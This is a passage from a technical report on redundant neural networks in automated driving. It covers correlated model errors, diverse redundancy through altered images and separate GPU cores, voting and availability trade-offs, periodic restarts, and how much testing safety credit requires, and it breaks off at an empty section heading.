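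*Hidden Clones* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Their errors were so correlated that, by a related measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. An algorithm that grouped the models only by their errors largely recovered their model families.

Different pretraining may also lose its value when developers fine-tune the whole network on the same images. In the optic-cup task, fine-tuning raised the correlation between networks with different pretraining from 0.31 to between 0.58 and 0.66. The effective number for a group of four fell from 2.4 to about 1.7. In the polyp task, the effective number hardly changed. One possible reason for the higher correlation is that fine-tuning lets the shared images shape the whole network. Another is that better training removes the errors peculiar to each network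 and leaves mainly errors on images that are hard for all of them.

Labels can also link the errors of models from different developers. Choi and colleagues compared two publicly released systems that outline abdominal organs in CT scans. The two systems' quality scores had a correlation of 0.976, nearly as high as the 0.988 between two versions of the same system, and a group of three models was equivalent to only 1.07 independent ones. One system was trained partly on labels made using the other. Both also belong to the same design family, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the labels from that of the design. Either way, choosing one system from each developer would have added almost no diversity.

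### Deliberate attacks

An attacker can make a network misclassify an image by altering it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Machida cites a case in which changing one pixel made a network label a red traffic light as green with over 90% confidence. A second network offers limited protection, because an image altered to fool one network often fools others. Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2014) that this happened even when the networks had different architectures or were trained on separate images.

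*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) proposes an explanation for why an attack on one network can also fool others. Training images contain faint patterns that help predict the label but mean nothing to people. Networks trained on similar images learn to use many of the same patterns, so changing those patterns can fool several networks at once.

Some researchers have trained groups of networks to be diverse as a defence against altered images. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), Pang and colleagues encouraged the networks in a group to spread probability differently over the wrong labels. Images altered to fool one network were then less likely to fool the others, and the group withstood the tested attacks better than an ordinary group did.

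In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues tailored attacks to 13 published defences, including this one, and defeated all of them. An attacker who knows which networks a system uses can search for one image that fools them all, so low error correlation on ordinary images is poor evidence that the networks will disagree under attack.

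## Can running one trained model several times catch its mistakes?

Running an existing model a second time adds only computation, while a second trained model needs its own images, labels, training and validation. Alcaide, Kosmidis and colleagues note in *Software-only Diverse Redundancy on GPUs for Autonomous Driving Platforms* (2019) that building two different components for one function may double the cost of design and verification.

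Running a trained network twice on the same image can reveal a temporary hardware fault, but the network will repeat its own mistakes. To catch those, the runs must differ in some way, and the easiest thing to change is the image.

### Altering the image between runs

In 2024 researchers at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center presented a scheme of this kind in *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities*. They alter the image, for instance by adding a little random noise, so that the network's calculations change but the expected result should not. The scheme needs no special hardware and is meant to protect against both random hardware faults and the model's own inaccuracies.

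The researchers released their software as *GPU Implementation of Semantic Diverse DMR and TMR for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (2024). It runs YOLOv4, an object detector, with the trained weights that YOLOv4's developers published. A three-run check works like this:

1. The software makes three versions of the image, such as the original, a mirror image and a copy shifted 5 pixels to the right.
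2. YOLOv4 processes each version.
3. The software reverses the mirroring and the shift in the detected boxes, so that all boxes refer to the original image.
4. It merges the three results by voting, by averaging or by taking the maximum.

The third step is essential. In an image 640 pixels wide, mirroring moves a pedestrian's box from pixels 100 to 140 to pixels 500 to 540, so the uncorrected boxes would not overlap. Even the 5-pixel shift could prevent a match for a small, distant pedestrian.

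The software offers 17 image alterations, including blur, sharpening, noise, small rotations and brightness changes. It puts cars, buses, lorries and motorbikes into a single vehicle class, so runs that differ only on the type of vehicle still count as agreeing. The researchers tested the scheme on everyday photographs from the COCO collection and street scenes from KITTI, and scored the merged detections with mAP. That score measures the quality of the final output, but a designer who wants the car to react to disagreements needs to know the share of the model's errors on which the runs disagree.

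An alteration also has to suit the task. Mirroring a street image keeps the same pedestrians in it but turns a left arrow on a sign into a right arrow. Turning the image upside down, another of the 17 options, would probably make a detector miss people it otherwise finds. The voter would then report a disagreement even though the first run was right.

Networks also differ in which alterations affect them. *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (2023) found that the image classifiers ResNet and AlexNet were highly sensitive to contrast changes but fairly robust to noise and blur. With these networks, slight noise would seldom change an answer, so it would expose few errors. Changing the contrast would probably expose more errors but also cause more false disagreements.

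### A flipped bit, an unstable answer and an unknown object

Most flipped bits do little harm. *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* reports that only about 1 to 3% of random flips silently changed a network's result. Computers usually store a network's numbers as a fraction and an exponent, so the damage depends on which bit flips. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while flipping the lowest fraction bit changes it by less than one ten-millionth.

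*Hardware faults that matter* (2022) found that a single harmful bit flip, though rare, could add well over 100 false objects to an image or remove about 90% of the correctly detected ones. Suppose a flip during the first run causes the model to miss nine of ten pedestrians, but the second run, on the mirrored image, finds all ten. Nine boxes then have no match, so the system detects the error, and a third run can show which result to trust.

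A permanent fault, or one in a stored weight that every run reads, affects all the runs. Altering the image can still help, because the same fault may then cause different errors. Suppose a broken circuit always sets the binary digit worth 8 to 1. It turns a 7 into a 15 but leaves an 8 unchanged. Two identical runs that calculate a 7 there would both get 15. If slight noise raises the value to 8 in the second run, only the first run is wrong. The Barcelona software can test this by injecting a fault into the same operation in every run. It can also inject a fault into one run alone.

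The scheme can also catch an unstable answer from a network running on working hardware. Suppose a classifier is given an image of a 20 speed-limit sign in patchy shade and scores "70" at 0.48 and "20" at 0.46. In a slightly brighter copy, it scores "70" at 0.45 and "20" at 0.49. The labels differ, so the voter withholds the output instead of reporting 70. The same check would have blocked a narrow decision for 20.

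Running one trained model on several versions of an image cannot catch a mistake that the model makes on every version. Suppose a detector was trained to find people and vehicles but never on images of cows, and a cow is standing in the road. The detector finds nothing in the original image, the mirror image or the shifted copy, so all three runs give the same wrong result, that the road is clear. More runs would not teach the detector to recognise cows, but a separately trained detector might have had cows in its training images.

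In a simple model, an altered run quickly becomes less likely to correct a wrong label as that label's lead over the right one grows. Let m be this lead, and suppose that each alteration changes it by a random amount that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If m equals σ, one altered run corrects the label about 16% of the time, and at least one of two does so about 29% of the time. If m is three times σ, one altered run corrects it about once in 740 times. Correct labels with equally small leads flip equally often, so the method resembles a rule that withholds narrow decisions. Doran and Reif found that such a rule reduced wrong answers only marginally.

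Stronger alterations increase σ and expose more errors. Beyond some point, they also hide digits or remove pedestrians, and the model fails on images it could previously handle.

### Using the next frame as the altered image

A moving camera supplies slightly different images without any processing. In *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems* (2022), Jha, Cui and colleagues run two copies of the same driving program and send them alternate frames. Two successive frames show nearly the same street but differ in many of their bits. For example, if a grey pixel brightens from 95 to 96 in each of its three colour values, 18 of its 24 bits change.

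A monitor compares the two copies' brake, throttle and steering commands and raises an alarm if they diverge too far. Many hardware faults never affect these commands, so this comparison avoids alarms about harmless faults. It also checks for effects on the car rather than for wrong detections.

Jha and colleagues injected faults into the processors of a simulated car. For every 100 dangerous faults in the graphics processor, the two-copy method would detect about 87 and raise about 13 unnecessary alarms (recall 0.87, precision 0.87). A monitor that looked for sudden jumps in a single program's commands would detect about 52 and raise about 254 unnecessary alarms (recall 0.52, precision 0.17). In runs without injected faults, the two-copy method raised no alarms.

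These results are good for a method that needs no second model, but they cover only hardware faults. Jha and colleagues exclude sensor failures and mistakes on unfamiliar input. Both copies contain the same trained networks, so neither would recognise the cow in any frame.

Each copy also receives only half the frames, so with a camera at 30 frames per second, it gets a new image every 67 milliseconds instead of every 33. Jha and colleagues cite earlier work in which 10 frames per second was safe in many driving situations, and they found no loss of safety in their own simulated drives. A fast-moving hazard close to the car would leave less margin.

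### Why two runs on one graphics processor can fail together

Cars usually run their networks on a graphics processor (GPU), which contains many small arithmetic units (cores) arranged in groups. The card that Alcaide and colleagues tested has 768 cores in six groups. Two runs of a program on such a chip share the chip as well as the program, so they may not be two separate channels.

If a defective core performs the same multiplication for both copies of the model, both results contain the same error, even if the runs are minutes apart. A brief drop in the supply voltage can disturb many cores at once. If both copies are performing the same step at that moment, the drop can corrupt them identically, even on different cores. The copies therefore need to use different cores and perform the same step at different times.

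Suppose the second copy starts 9 microseconds after the first, and the voltage drops when the first copy is 50 microseconds into its work. The second copy is then 41 microseconds into its work, so the two copies are performing different calculations and any errors are likely to differ.

Alcaide and colleagues measured natural delays of 9 to 18 microseconds between two copies, because the main processor launches them one after the other. They assumed that the delay persisted until both copies finished, which an ordinary GPU does not guarantee. Whether the copies used different cores depended on the program:

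- A medium-sized program left enough room for its copy, so the two copies ran side by side on different groups of cores.
- A very short program finished before its copy started, so both copies could use the same cores. Alcaide and colleagues suggest running it on the car's safety processor instead.
- A large program filled the GPU, so its copy had to wait and could then use the same cores. Dividing the work differently let both copies run at once, but made two such programs about 2.5 times slower than ordinary repeated execution.

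In *High-Integrity GPU Designs for Critical Real-Time Automotive Systems* (2019), Alcaide, Kosmidis and colleagues proposed two new rules for the scheduler, the part of the GPU that assigns work to cores. The first reserves half of the core groups for each copy. The second runs the copies one after the other and starts them on different groups, so that each piece of work runs on different cores the second time. Both rules separate the copies in place and time, but NVIDIA's software did not let programmers choose the core groups, so the researchers tested the rules in a simulator.

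The scheduler is still a weakness. A fault in it could send both copies to the same cores without changing any result, and nobody would notice until a core also failed. Alcaide and colleagues therefore call for periodic tests of the scheduler.

On Intel's GPUs, software can do more of this without a new chip. *A software-only approach to enable diverse redundancy on Intel GPUs* (Andriotis, Serrano Cases and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that guarantees redundant copies use physically different execution units. *Increased reliability on Intel GPUs via software diverse redundancy* (Andriotis, 2023) explains how. A program uses special functions to identify which hardware thread, or slot for executing work, it is running on. The program fills every slot on the GPU, then gives half of them to each copy.

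Andriotis and colleagues describe the overhead as acceptable, though it should depend heavily on how much of the GPU a network can use. A small network that occupies half of the GPU slows down little when a copy runs on the other half, but running two copies of a network that keeps the whole GPU busy would take roughly twice as long.

How much repeated runs add depends on the protection already in the chip. Saxena reports that chip-level protections, such as error-correcting codes, eliminated silent errors from transient faults in his tests of object detectors but miss some permanent faults. Before protection, he estimates hundreds of permanent faults and tens of thousands of transient faults per billion hours. On a well-protected chip, a second run may therefore be most useful against permanent faults, but it can miss them if both runs use the same cores.

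### Networks in lockstep

Safety processors in cars often use lockstep, in which two cores execute the same instructions, usually with a small delay between them, and a circuit compares their outputs. This detects a fault almost immediately, before it can spread. Doran and colleagues have worked on lockstep hardware for neural networks, and their early measurements may support their view that such networks need synchronising.

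GPUs allow only a looser form of redundancy. The safety processor starts both copies of the program, waits for their results and compares them at the end. For most of the programs that Alcaide and colleagues tested, the comparison took less than 1% of the running time. It had to allow for small rounding differences between the copies.

Lockstep is hard to combine with altered images. Two copies that process the same image should produce nearly the same numbers in every layer, so a checker can compare them early. Different images produce different numbers inside the network, so the system has to wait and compare the finished detections. This might catch unstable answers, but the system may detect a hardware fault later.

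### What the extra runs cost

| Method | Cost | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a driving program on alternate frames | Same processor, twice the memory | One copy |
| Two copies that each process every frame | Twice the processors and memory | One copy |
| Each copy on half of the GPU | Almost no extra time for 9 of 11 programs, 10% at worst | Two copies without this control |
| One copy after the other on different cores | Up to 99% more time | Two copies without this control |

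The first two rows come from Jha and colleagues, and the last two from simulations by Alcaide and colleagues. The small overheads in the third row cover only keeping the two copies apart, and they come on top of the overhead of running two copies.

The extra running time varies greatly with the program. Alcaide and colleagues found that running the work twice in succession on a real GPU added little to the total time of nearly all their test programs, which spent most of their time on things other than GPU work. Two programs dominated by GPU work slowed down noticeably. In the other 2019 paper, which looked more closely at the GPU work and its data transfers, one program took 32.5 times as long with redundancy, mainly because the doubled data no longer fitted in fast memory and there was a lot of data to compare.

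These were general-purpose test programs, not deep networks that detect objects in images. An object detector spends much of its time on GPU arithmetic, so it probably resembles the two programs that slowed down. If one run takes 10 milliseconds, three successive runs take 30, which leaves about 3 milliseconds before the next frame from a camera at 30 frames per second. The Barcelona software processes the altered images together on a single GPU, but its developers say maximum performance requires three parallel computing units.

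Energy use rises with the number of runs. If a run takes 10 milliseconds and draws 20 watts, a detector processing 30 frames per second needs an average of 6 watts with one run per frame and 18 watts with three. Sending alternate frames to two copies avoids most of this increase because the total number of runs stays the same.

Running several separately trained models of the same size would take about as much time and energy as running one model several times. It would also take more memory, because each model has its own weights. Repeated runs can share one set of weights, but a fault in a shared weight then affects every run. Using one model mainly saves development work, but engineers still have to show that it works on mirrored, shifted or noisy images and that these alterations do not cause too many false disagreements.

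Running a second model can even be faster than rerunning the first. Doran and Reif's simple checker network exposed more than half of the main network's errors on handwritten digits. Rerunning the main network on the same images would have exposed none of them. Rerunning it on altered images might have exposed some, but each run would have taken about 40 times as long as running the checker.

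## What happens to availability when a model fails or the models disagree?

A redundant system can fail to deliver an output for two reasons. A channel may have stopped, for example because its computer lost power or its program crashed. Or every channel may be running, but the voter withholds the output because the channels disagree.

Disagreements between models tend to interrupt output for less time than a model failure does. Suppose a camera system running at 30 frames per second gives no output for a total of 36 seconds in an hour's drive. Its availability is 99%, whether the loss comes from many single-frame disagreements or one crashed program. At 30 metres per second, a car covers one metre during each single-frame gap, but more than a kilometre during a 36-second crash.

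### Channels that stop

A system that needs only one of its two channels is unavailable only when both are out of service. If each channel is out 1% of the time and their outages are independent, both are out 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). Over a year of continuous operation, that is about 53 minutes, compared with 88 hours for a single channel.

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's downtime has a cause that stops both, such as a failed power supply. Common causes then stop both channels 0.1% of the time, and separate causes stop each channel 0.9% of the time:

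Both out = 0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) ≈ 0.11%

That is about nine and a half hours a year, almost all of it from common causes. A third channel would hardly help, because the 0.1% from common causes would remain. Halving the share of common causes would cut the total to about 0.06%.

Diversity between the networks does not protect against this kind of failure. Two networks with different architectures and training images still stop together when a shared power supply, camera or graphics processor fails. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model cloud services. The finding comes from data centres, not cars, but it suggests that different models on the same infrastructure could go down together. Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024* describes sufficient independence between subsystems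 as a key challenge in implementing a driving architecture in hardware and software.

The number of channels that must be running matters as much as the number installed. The table uses the same 1% downtime per channel:

| Arrangement | Unavailable if channels stop independently | Unavailable if a tenth of downtime has a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| One-out-of-two (either is enough) | 0.01% | 0.11% |
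| Two-out-of-two (both must run) | 1.99% | 1.89% |
| Two-out-of-three (any two must run) | 0.03% | 0.12% |

A two-out-of-two system is unavailable almost twice as often as a single channel because it loses its output when either channel stops, but it compares every output before releasing it. Common-cause failures slightly improve its availability because more of the channels' downtime overlaps. A two-out-of-three system always has two outputs to compare and is almost as available as a one-out-of-two system, but it needs a third channel.

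These figures assume that someone repairs the stopped channels. Julitz, Tordeux and Löwer (2022), in *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems*, calculated how long different arrangements would survive without repair. Systems that needed only one working controller lasted longest, but Julitz and colleagues ruled them out because such systems cannot check outputs by majority vote. Among systems with three controllers, they preferred the two-out-of-three system, but it eventually became less likely to be working than a single controller with a single sensor.

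This happens because any of the three controllers can fail first, and the system then needs both of the remaining two. Julitz and colleagues assumed one failure per 10,000 hours for each controller. At that rate, and ignoring the sensors, a two-out-of-three system is more likely than a single controller to still be working for about the first 6,900 hours, and less likely after that. Over a one-hour trip that starts with three working controllers, however, the chance of losing two is about 3 in 100 million, compared with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure for a single controller. The third controller is therefore most useful if someone replaces failed ones between trips. Julitz and colleagues also recommend more research on two-out-of-four systems, which remain more reliable than a single controller for much longer, but they leave open whether the gain justifies the cost.

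### Running on two channels, then on one

If three channels fail independently and each is down 1% of the time, all three are running 97% of the time, exactly two 2.9% of the time, and exactly one 0.03% of the time. A designer has to decide what the voter does in each case.

Wen and colleagues change the voting rule as channels drop out. With three channels running, the voter needs two matching outputs. With two, it needs both to match and otherwise skips the output. With one, it accepts that channel's output.

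Under these rules, losing one of three channels can make the remaining outputs more trustworthy. In the worked example with German traffic signs, a majority vote among three models let through up to 590 wrong labels in 10,000, while a pair that had to agree let through at most 279. However, the voter then withheld about 700 outputs. If a second channel is lost, the last model's outputs all go through unchecked, and a single model let through 629 wrong labels. A designer could instead use the last channel only to bring the vehicle to a safe stop.

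Julitz and colleagues also describe a "dual-fail-safe" design with two separate computers, each containing a pair of channels that check each other. If one pair detects a fault, the other computer takes over, so the system doesn't have to run on one unchecked channel. Until someone restores the failed computer, the system can still detect another fault and stop, but it can't keep running after one.

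If each channel is independently down 1% of the time, each pair is unavailable about 2% of the time, and both pairs are unavailable at once about 0.04% of the time. Two-out-of-three voting has slightly less downtime and uses one fewer channel, but the two pairs run on separate computers, which are less likely to fail from the same cause. The design handles hardware faults better than model insufficiencies, because a half-hidden sign that makes one pair of models disagree may well make the other pair disagree too, in which case neither computer produces an output.

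### Restarting damaged models

A voter can easily exclude a crashed model because it sends nothing, but a model with corrupted weights keeps producing outputs, and the voter may keep counting them. To study whether regular restarts would help, Wen and colleagues changed randomly chosen weights in each of their three traffic-sign networks, which raised the mean error rate from 6.3% to 24.0%. The error rate of AlexNet, the most accurate of the three, rose from 4.0% to 24.5%.

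They then put these error rates into a mathematical model in which a network is healthy, compromised or stopped. On average, a healthy network becomes compromised after 1,523 seconds, about 25 minutes, and stops after another 1,523 seconds. The system detects the stop and restarts the network in half a second. In a second version of the model, the system also restarts one randomly chosen network every five minutes, even if nothing seems wrong, and the network reloads from a safe part of memory.

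| Networks | Modelled reliability without periodic restarts | With periodic restarts |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| Two | 0.944 | 0.967 |
| Three | 0.903 | 0.953 |

Without periodic restarts, a single network spends about half its time healthy, with a reliability of 0.937, and half compromised, with a reliability of 0.760, which gives an average of 0.848. Restarting it every five minutes cuts the compromised share to roughly 9%. In these results, one network with periodic restarts is more reliable than three without them, and it needs far less computing.

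However, restarts only repair damage that occurs after installation. A network that never learned to read a half-hidden 20 still cannot read it after a restart, because it reloads the same weights. The benefit also depends heavily on the assumed 25 minutes, which Wen and colleagues took from earlier work and describe as hard to estimate. If damage were much rarer, restarts would add little.

More surprisingly, two networks score higher on reliability than three because of how Wen and colleagues define it. With two networks, the voter skips the output when they disagree, and a skipped output does not count as a failure. With three, an output counts as a failure whenever two or more networks are wrong.

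Their assumptions also imply how often two networks would disagree. Without periodic restarts, the pair would give the car the right label for about 75% of inputs, a wrong one for 6% and none for 19%. A single network would be right on 85% and wrong on 15%. The pair makes far fewer undetected errors, but its score of 0.944 doesn't count missing labels as failures. If it did, the pair would score lower than the single network.

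### Errors in the published formulas

Apart from this question of definition, the published numbers for three networks are wrong. Wen and colleagues report an error overlap of α = 0.444, but the reliabilities they list for individual states imply a value of about 0.37. For example, they list 0.9767 for two healthy networks. Their formula for that state is 1 − αp, which gives 0.9767 at p = 0.0629 only if α is about 0.37.

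A larger problem lies in the expression for three networks in the same condition. Early in the paper, the probability that a majority vote fails is

3αp(1 − α) + α²p

The expression that produced the results is instead

[3αp(1 − α) + α²]p

This multiplies the first term by p twice. Since p is small, the calculation leaves out nearly all the inputs on which exactly two networks are wrong. As a result, it gives three compromised networks a reliability of 0.927 but two healthy networks and one compromised network only 0.882, as if damaging the two healthy networks would improve the system.

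With α = 0.37, the earlier formula gives 0.947 for three healthy networks and 0.799 for three compromised ones. The result for three networks without periodic restarts then falls from 0.903 to about 0.86, barely above the 0.848 for one network. With periodic restarts, the result is at most about 0.947, below the published 0.953. These corrected values are approximate because the expressions for mixtures of healthy and compromised networks do not match the earlier formula either. The correction does not affect the results for two networks, so it widens their lead over three, though that lead still depends on treating skipped outputs as harmless.

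### What skipped outputs did to a simulated car

The earlier CARLA experiment suggests that skipped outputs can be dangerous. In that experiment, the car kept its previous speed and acceleration when its object detectors did not agree. Wen and colleagues had the car follow another vehicle along a single-lane road with one, two or three detectors running, and damaged some of the detectors by changing their weights.

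| Detectors running | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| One healthy | 0 of 30 |
| One compromised | 27 of 30 |
| Two healthy | 0 of 10 |
| One healthy, one compromised | 13 of 20 |
| Two compromised | 9 of 10 |
| Three healthy | 0 of 10 |
| Two healthy, one compromised | 0 of 20 |
| One healthy, two compromised | 12 of 20 |
| Three compromised | 8 of 10 |

A healthy detector alone never led to a collision, but pairing it with a compromised one led to collisions in 13 of 20 runs. The compromised detector could block the healthy one's output, though it could not outvote it. The car started close behind another vehicle and tended to hit it from behind when the detectors disagreed about it. These collisions also came sooner, at around frame 65 on average, compared with frames 89 to 119 for a compromised detector alone.

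The reliability formulas rank the same situations in the opposite order from the simulator. They give a reliability of 0.944 for one healthy and one compromised network, and 0.882 for two healthy networks and one compromised network. In the simulator, the first combination crashed in most runs and the second in none. The networks and tasks differ, and all the driving took place on one short stretch of road, so the collision counts are weak evidence about other traffic. But they show that a disagreement cannot be counted as a success if the car simply carries on afterwards.

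In the later study, Wen and colleagues tested periodic restarts with three detectors on eight simulated routes. They drove each route five times, for about 30 seconds each time. Without periodic restarts, the car collided in 33 of 40 runs. When the system restarted one detector every three seconds, it collided in none. On one route they also tried longer intervals. The car collided in one of five runs with restarts every five seconds, in two of five with restarts every seven seconds, and in three of five with restarts every nine seconds.

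The difference is too large to be chance, but the conditions favoured restarts. A detector became compromised after eight seconds on average, instead of the 25 minutes assumed for the traffic-sign networks. The restart mechanism also had a two-thirds chance of prioritising compromised detectors, which a real car could do only if it could tell which ones were compromised. Wen and colleagues did not test one detector on its own with the same restarts, so the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit came from having three.

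### Handing over to another channel

Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, point out that stopping an automated vehicle as soon as the system detects a critical error could be very risky, for example in the left lane of a motorway or in a tunnel. They also doubt that duplicating the whole driving function is enough. Duplication may improve availability, but the system would still need a way to decide what to do when the two copies disagree.

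Their design has a main channel that drives and a simpler supervisor that takes over if the main channel fails. The supervisor only has to bring the car to a condition of minimal risk, for instance by moving it to the side of the road. If the supervisor fails, the car must also end the trip safely, because it no longer has a backup. The car therefore needs both channels to continue a trip but only one to end it safely. If each channel is independently down 1% of the time, as in the earlier example, the car would have to end or refuse a trip about 2% of the time but would be unable to stop safely only 0.01% of the time.

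If a supervisor can only stop the car, each of its false alarms reduces availability. In *The Safety Shell*, Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023) propose making every channel a complete driving system, with its own view of the road and its own planned path. An arbiter checks each path against what all the channels perceive, so an obstacle counts if any channel reports it. The affirmative rule for merging detections also accepts an object that only one model reports, but here the car does not have to brake for every false object, because a channel that falsely detects a pedestrian can also plan a path around him.

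The arbiter can delay its response to a disagreement because it continuously calculates how long the car could follow its current path before even emergency braking would come too late. In one simulated case, the first channel placed a pedestrian too far from the road and planned to drive on, while the second detected that the pedestrian was about to cross. With 1.6 seconds left, the arbiter kept the first channel in control in case it corrected itself. With 1.5 seconds left, it switched to the second channel, which continued the journey safely. If neither channel had found a safe path, the arbiter would have started emergency braking with 0.4 seconds left. Waiting prevents a momentary error from interrupting the trip, but it leaves less time to brake gently.

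Hanselaar and colleagues compared designs in simulated traffic by giving particular channels a fault. The table shows how often the car collided when channels missed a real road user, and how often it reached its destination:

| Design | First channel misses a road user | First two channels miss the same road user | Second channel sees a pedestrian who is not there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main channel with a checker that can only stop the car | 0% collided, 0% arrived | 100% collided, 0% arrived | 0% arrived |
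| Two full channels with an arbiter | 0% collided, 100% arrived | 100% collided, 0% arrived | 100% arrived |
| Three full channels with an arbiter | 0% collided, 100% arrived | 0% collided, 100% arrived | 100% arrived |

If one channel has a fault, the second full channel preserves both safety and availability. If both channels miss the same road user, the second channel gives no protection because the arbiter has no disagreement to act on. The third channel prevented the resulting collisions because Hanselaar and colleagues left it unaffected. They chose which channels would fail, so the percentages illustrate what happens in each case, not how often each case would occur. They know of no method for measuring how much the unknown weaknesses of real channels overlap.

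The simulations were also optimistic because, apart from the faults that the researchers added, every channel perceived the road correctly and accurately predicted the movements of others for up to three seconds. In a crowded street, each channel might classify the others' plans as dangerous, and Hanselaar and colleagues acknowledge that the car could become unable to move. Two or three complete driving systems also cost much more than one with a simple checker.

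A cheaper way to limit false alarms is to have the car react only when more than one sensor channel indicates a problem. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), BMW's Personal Pilot L3 switches to a safe fallback path if the car violates two or more safety constraints, each calculated from a different sensor channel. A false object in one channel therefore doesn't trigger the fallback on its own.

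Requiring two sensor channels to agree also means that the car does not react to a real danger detected by only one. Suppose each of three channels raises false alarms 1% of the time and misses 1% of real dangers, independently of the others. If one alarm is enough, the car reacts needlessly about 3% of the time and misses one danger in a million. If two are needed, needless reactions fall to 0.03%, but missed dangers rise to 0.03%, about 300 times as many. BMW's design limits this risk with a further channel for normal driving, which uses all the sensors together and takes safety constraints into account.

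### Choosing a model instead of voting

How often a voter withholds an output also depends on how it combines the models' outputs. The weighted vote that Gao and colleagues use can still choose a label when three classifiers give three different ones. This restores availability, but the system no longer treats the disagreement as a warning. By contrast, *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) combines several generative models and gives no answer when their likely outputs overlap too little. Even safe models may overlap very little because of incidental differences in training, so this method can withhold many usable answers.

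The cascade that Aldomà and colleagues built places a selector network before each classifier instead of comparing the classifiers' outputs. The selector estimates the probability that its classifier will label the image correctly, and the classifier answers only if that estimate exceeds a threshold, set above 0.9. Otherwise the image goes to the next selector.

Each later classifier trains only on images that the earlier selectors rejected, so it specialises in the harder ones. Aldomà and colleagues also retrain each selector to account for how well the next classifier would handle an image, so that the selector can pass on images the next classifier is more likely to classify correctly.

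Aldomà and colleagues' counts for the 12,630 test images show what each stage of the cascade contributed:

| Stage | Answered | Right | Wrong | Share of its answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7,358 | 6,658 | 700 | 9.5% |
| Second | 1,309 | 1,148 | 161 | 12.3% |
| Third | 430 | 288 | 142 | 33.0% |
| All three | 9,097 | 8,094 | 1,003 | 11.0% |

The first stage alone answered 58.3% of the images and got 5.5% of all images wrong. The full cascade answered 72.0% and got 7.9% wrong. The later classifiers increased availability by about 14 percentage points, but their answers were less reliable than the first stage's.

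The third stage is hard to justify. Its selector was supposed to release an answer only if it estimated at least a 90% chance that the classifier would be right, yet a third of the answers were wrong. Without that stage, the system would have answered 68.6% of the images and got 6.8% wrong. Removing it would lose 288 correct answers but avoid 142 wrong ones, which would be worthwhile for a car that can operate without the label.

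A cascade saves computation because later stages run only on images that earlier ones reject. But only one classifier labels each image, so there is no second label to check it against. Detecting errors therefore depends on the selectors, which are neural networks trained on the same images as the first classifier. If a selector accepts a wrong label, the error goes undetected.

The experiment does not show that three classifiers are better than one with a good selector. A fair comparison would lower the first selector's threshold until the first classifier answered 72.0% of the images, then count that classifier's errors. The cascade would be better if the single classifier made more than 1,003 errors. Aldomà and colleagues do not report this test. Their selectors also have a convolutional layer, which generally helps with images, while the classifiers have none. Some of the benefit may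 therefore come from adding a more capable network rather than from the cascade.

Better classifiers might have made the cascade unnecessary at this level of accuracy. The AlexNet that Wen and colleagues trained classified every image in the same test set and got 4.0% wrong, or about 500 images. Aldomà and colleagues note that their method works with any classifier, including more accurate ones, but those leave fewer errors for the selectors to find.

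A system that withholds doubtful outputs may also have to prove that the rest are accurate enough, and a shortage of test images can then reduce availability. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many answered test cases this proof requires. Suppose at least 90% of a system's answers must be right, and 95% are. To have an 80% chance of proving that the system meets this target, with at most a 5% risk of approving a system that falls short, the developer needs 179 answered cases. If the system has to meet the target separately for each of 50 groups, such as different kinds of sign, the developer needs 450 cases per group. If only 91% of the answers are right, the developer needs 13,407 per group.

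The German traffic sign test set has 43 kinds of sign, with an average of 294 images of each. Even if a classifier labelled 95% of signs correctly, testing would probably fail to prove that accuracy for many kinds of sign. A system allowed to report only the proven kinds would have to withhold its labels for the rest, including many correct ones.

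## How much safety credit can redundant networks earn?

A design earns safety credit for redundancy when an assessor accepts weaker evidence for each channel because another channel backs it up. For example, an assessor might accept two networks that each miss one obstacle in a thousand instead of one network that misses one in a million. Developers can seek this credit through statistical testing or the rules of a safety standard. Either way, they have to show that the channels rarely fail together.

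### How much testing a rare failure takes

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial. It gets through N independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^N. To conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a system failing at rate p would manage it at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^N ≤ 0.05, so N ≥ −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p

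A tester needs about 3,000 correct readings in a row to show that a sign reader makes fewer than one mistake per 1,000 signs. If the sign reader makes one mistake during the test, the tester needs about 4,700 readings in total.

Gottschalk and colleagues applied this rule to German traffic, which in 2019 had about one death per 250 million kilometres. In their most favourable case, automated cars have to be ten times safer than that, and perception errors are allowed to cause half of the remaining deaths. The limit for perception errors is then one death per 5 billion kilometres (p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per kilometre), so the test has to cover 15 billion kilometres without a death. With one image every ten metres, that is 1.5 trillion images. Labelling them by hand, at five minutes per image and the minimum wage, would cost €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Under their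 least favourable assumptions, the test needs 23,000 trillion images.

Independent channels would greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose a car has two channels, each of which can make it brake, so that it misses a road user only if both channels do. If each fails with probability p and their failures are independent, both fail with probability p². Each channel then only has to fail less than once in about 71,000 kilometres, because the square of 1/71,000 is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The tester has to prove this for both channels, so Gottschalk and colleagues allow a 2.5% risk of error for each instead of 5%, which raises the factor of 3 to 3.7. Each channel therefore needs about 261,000 kilometres of testing, or 52 million images in total for both. Labelling them would cost about €40 million at the same wage.

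### What a small correlation does to the saving

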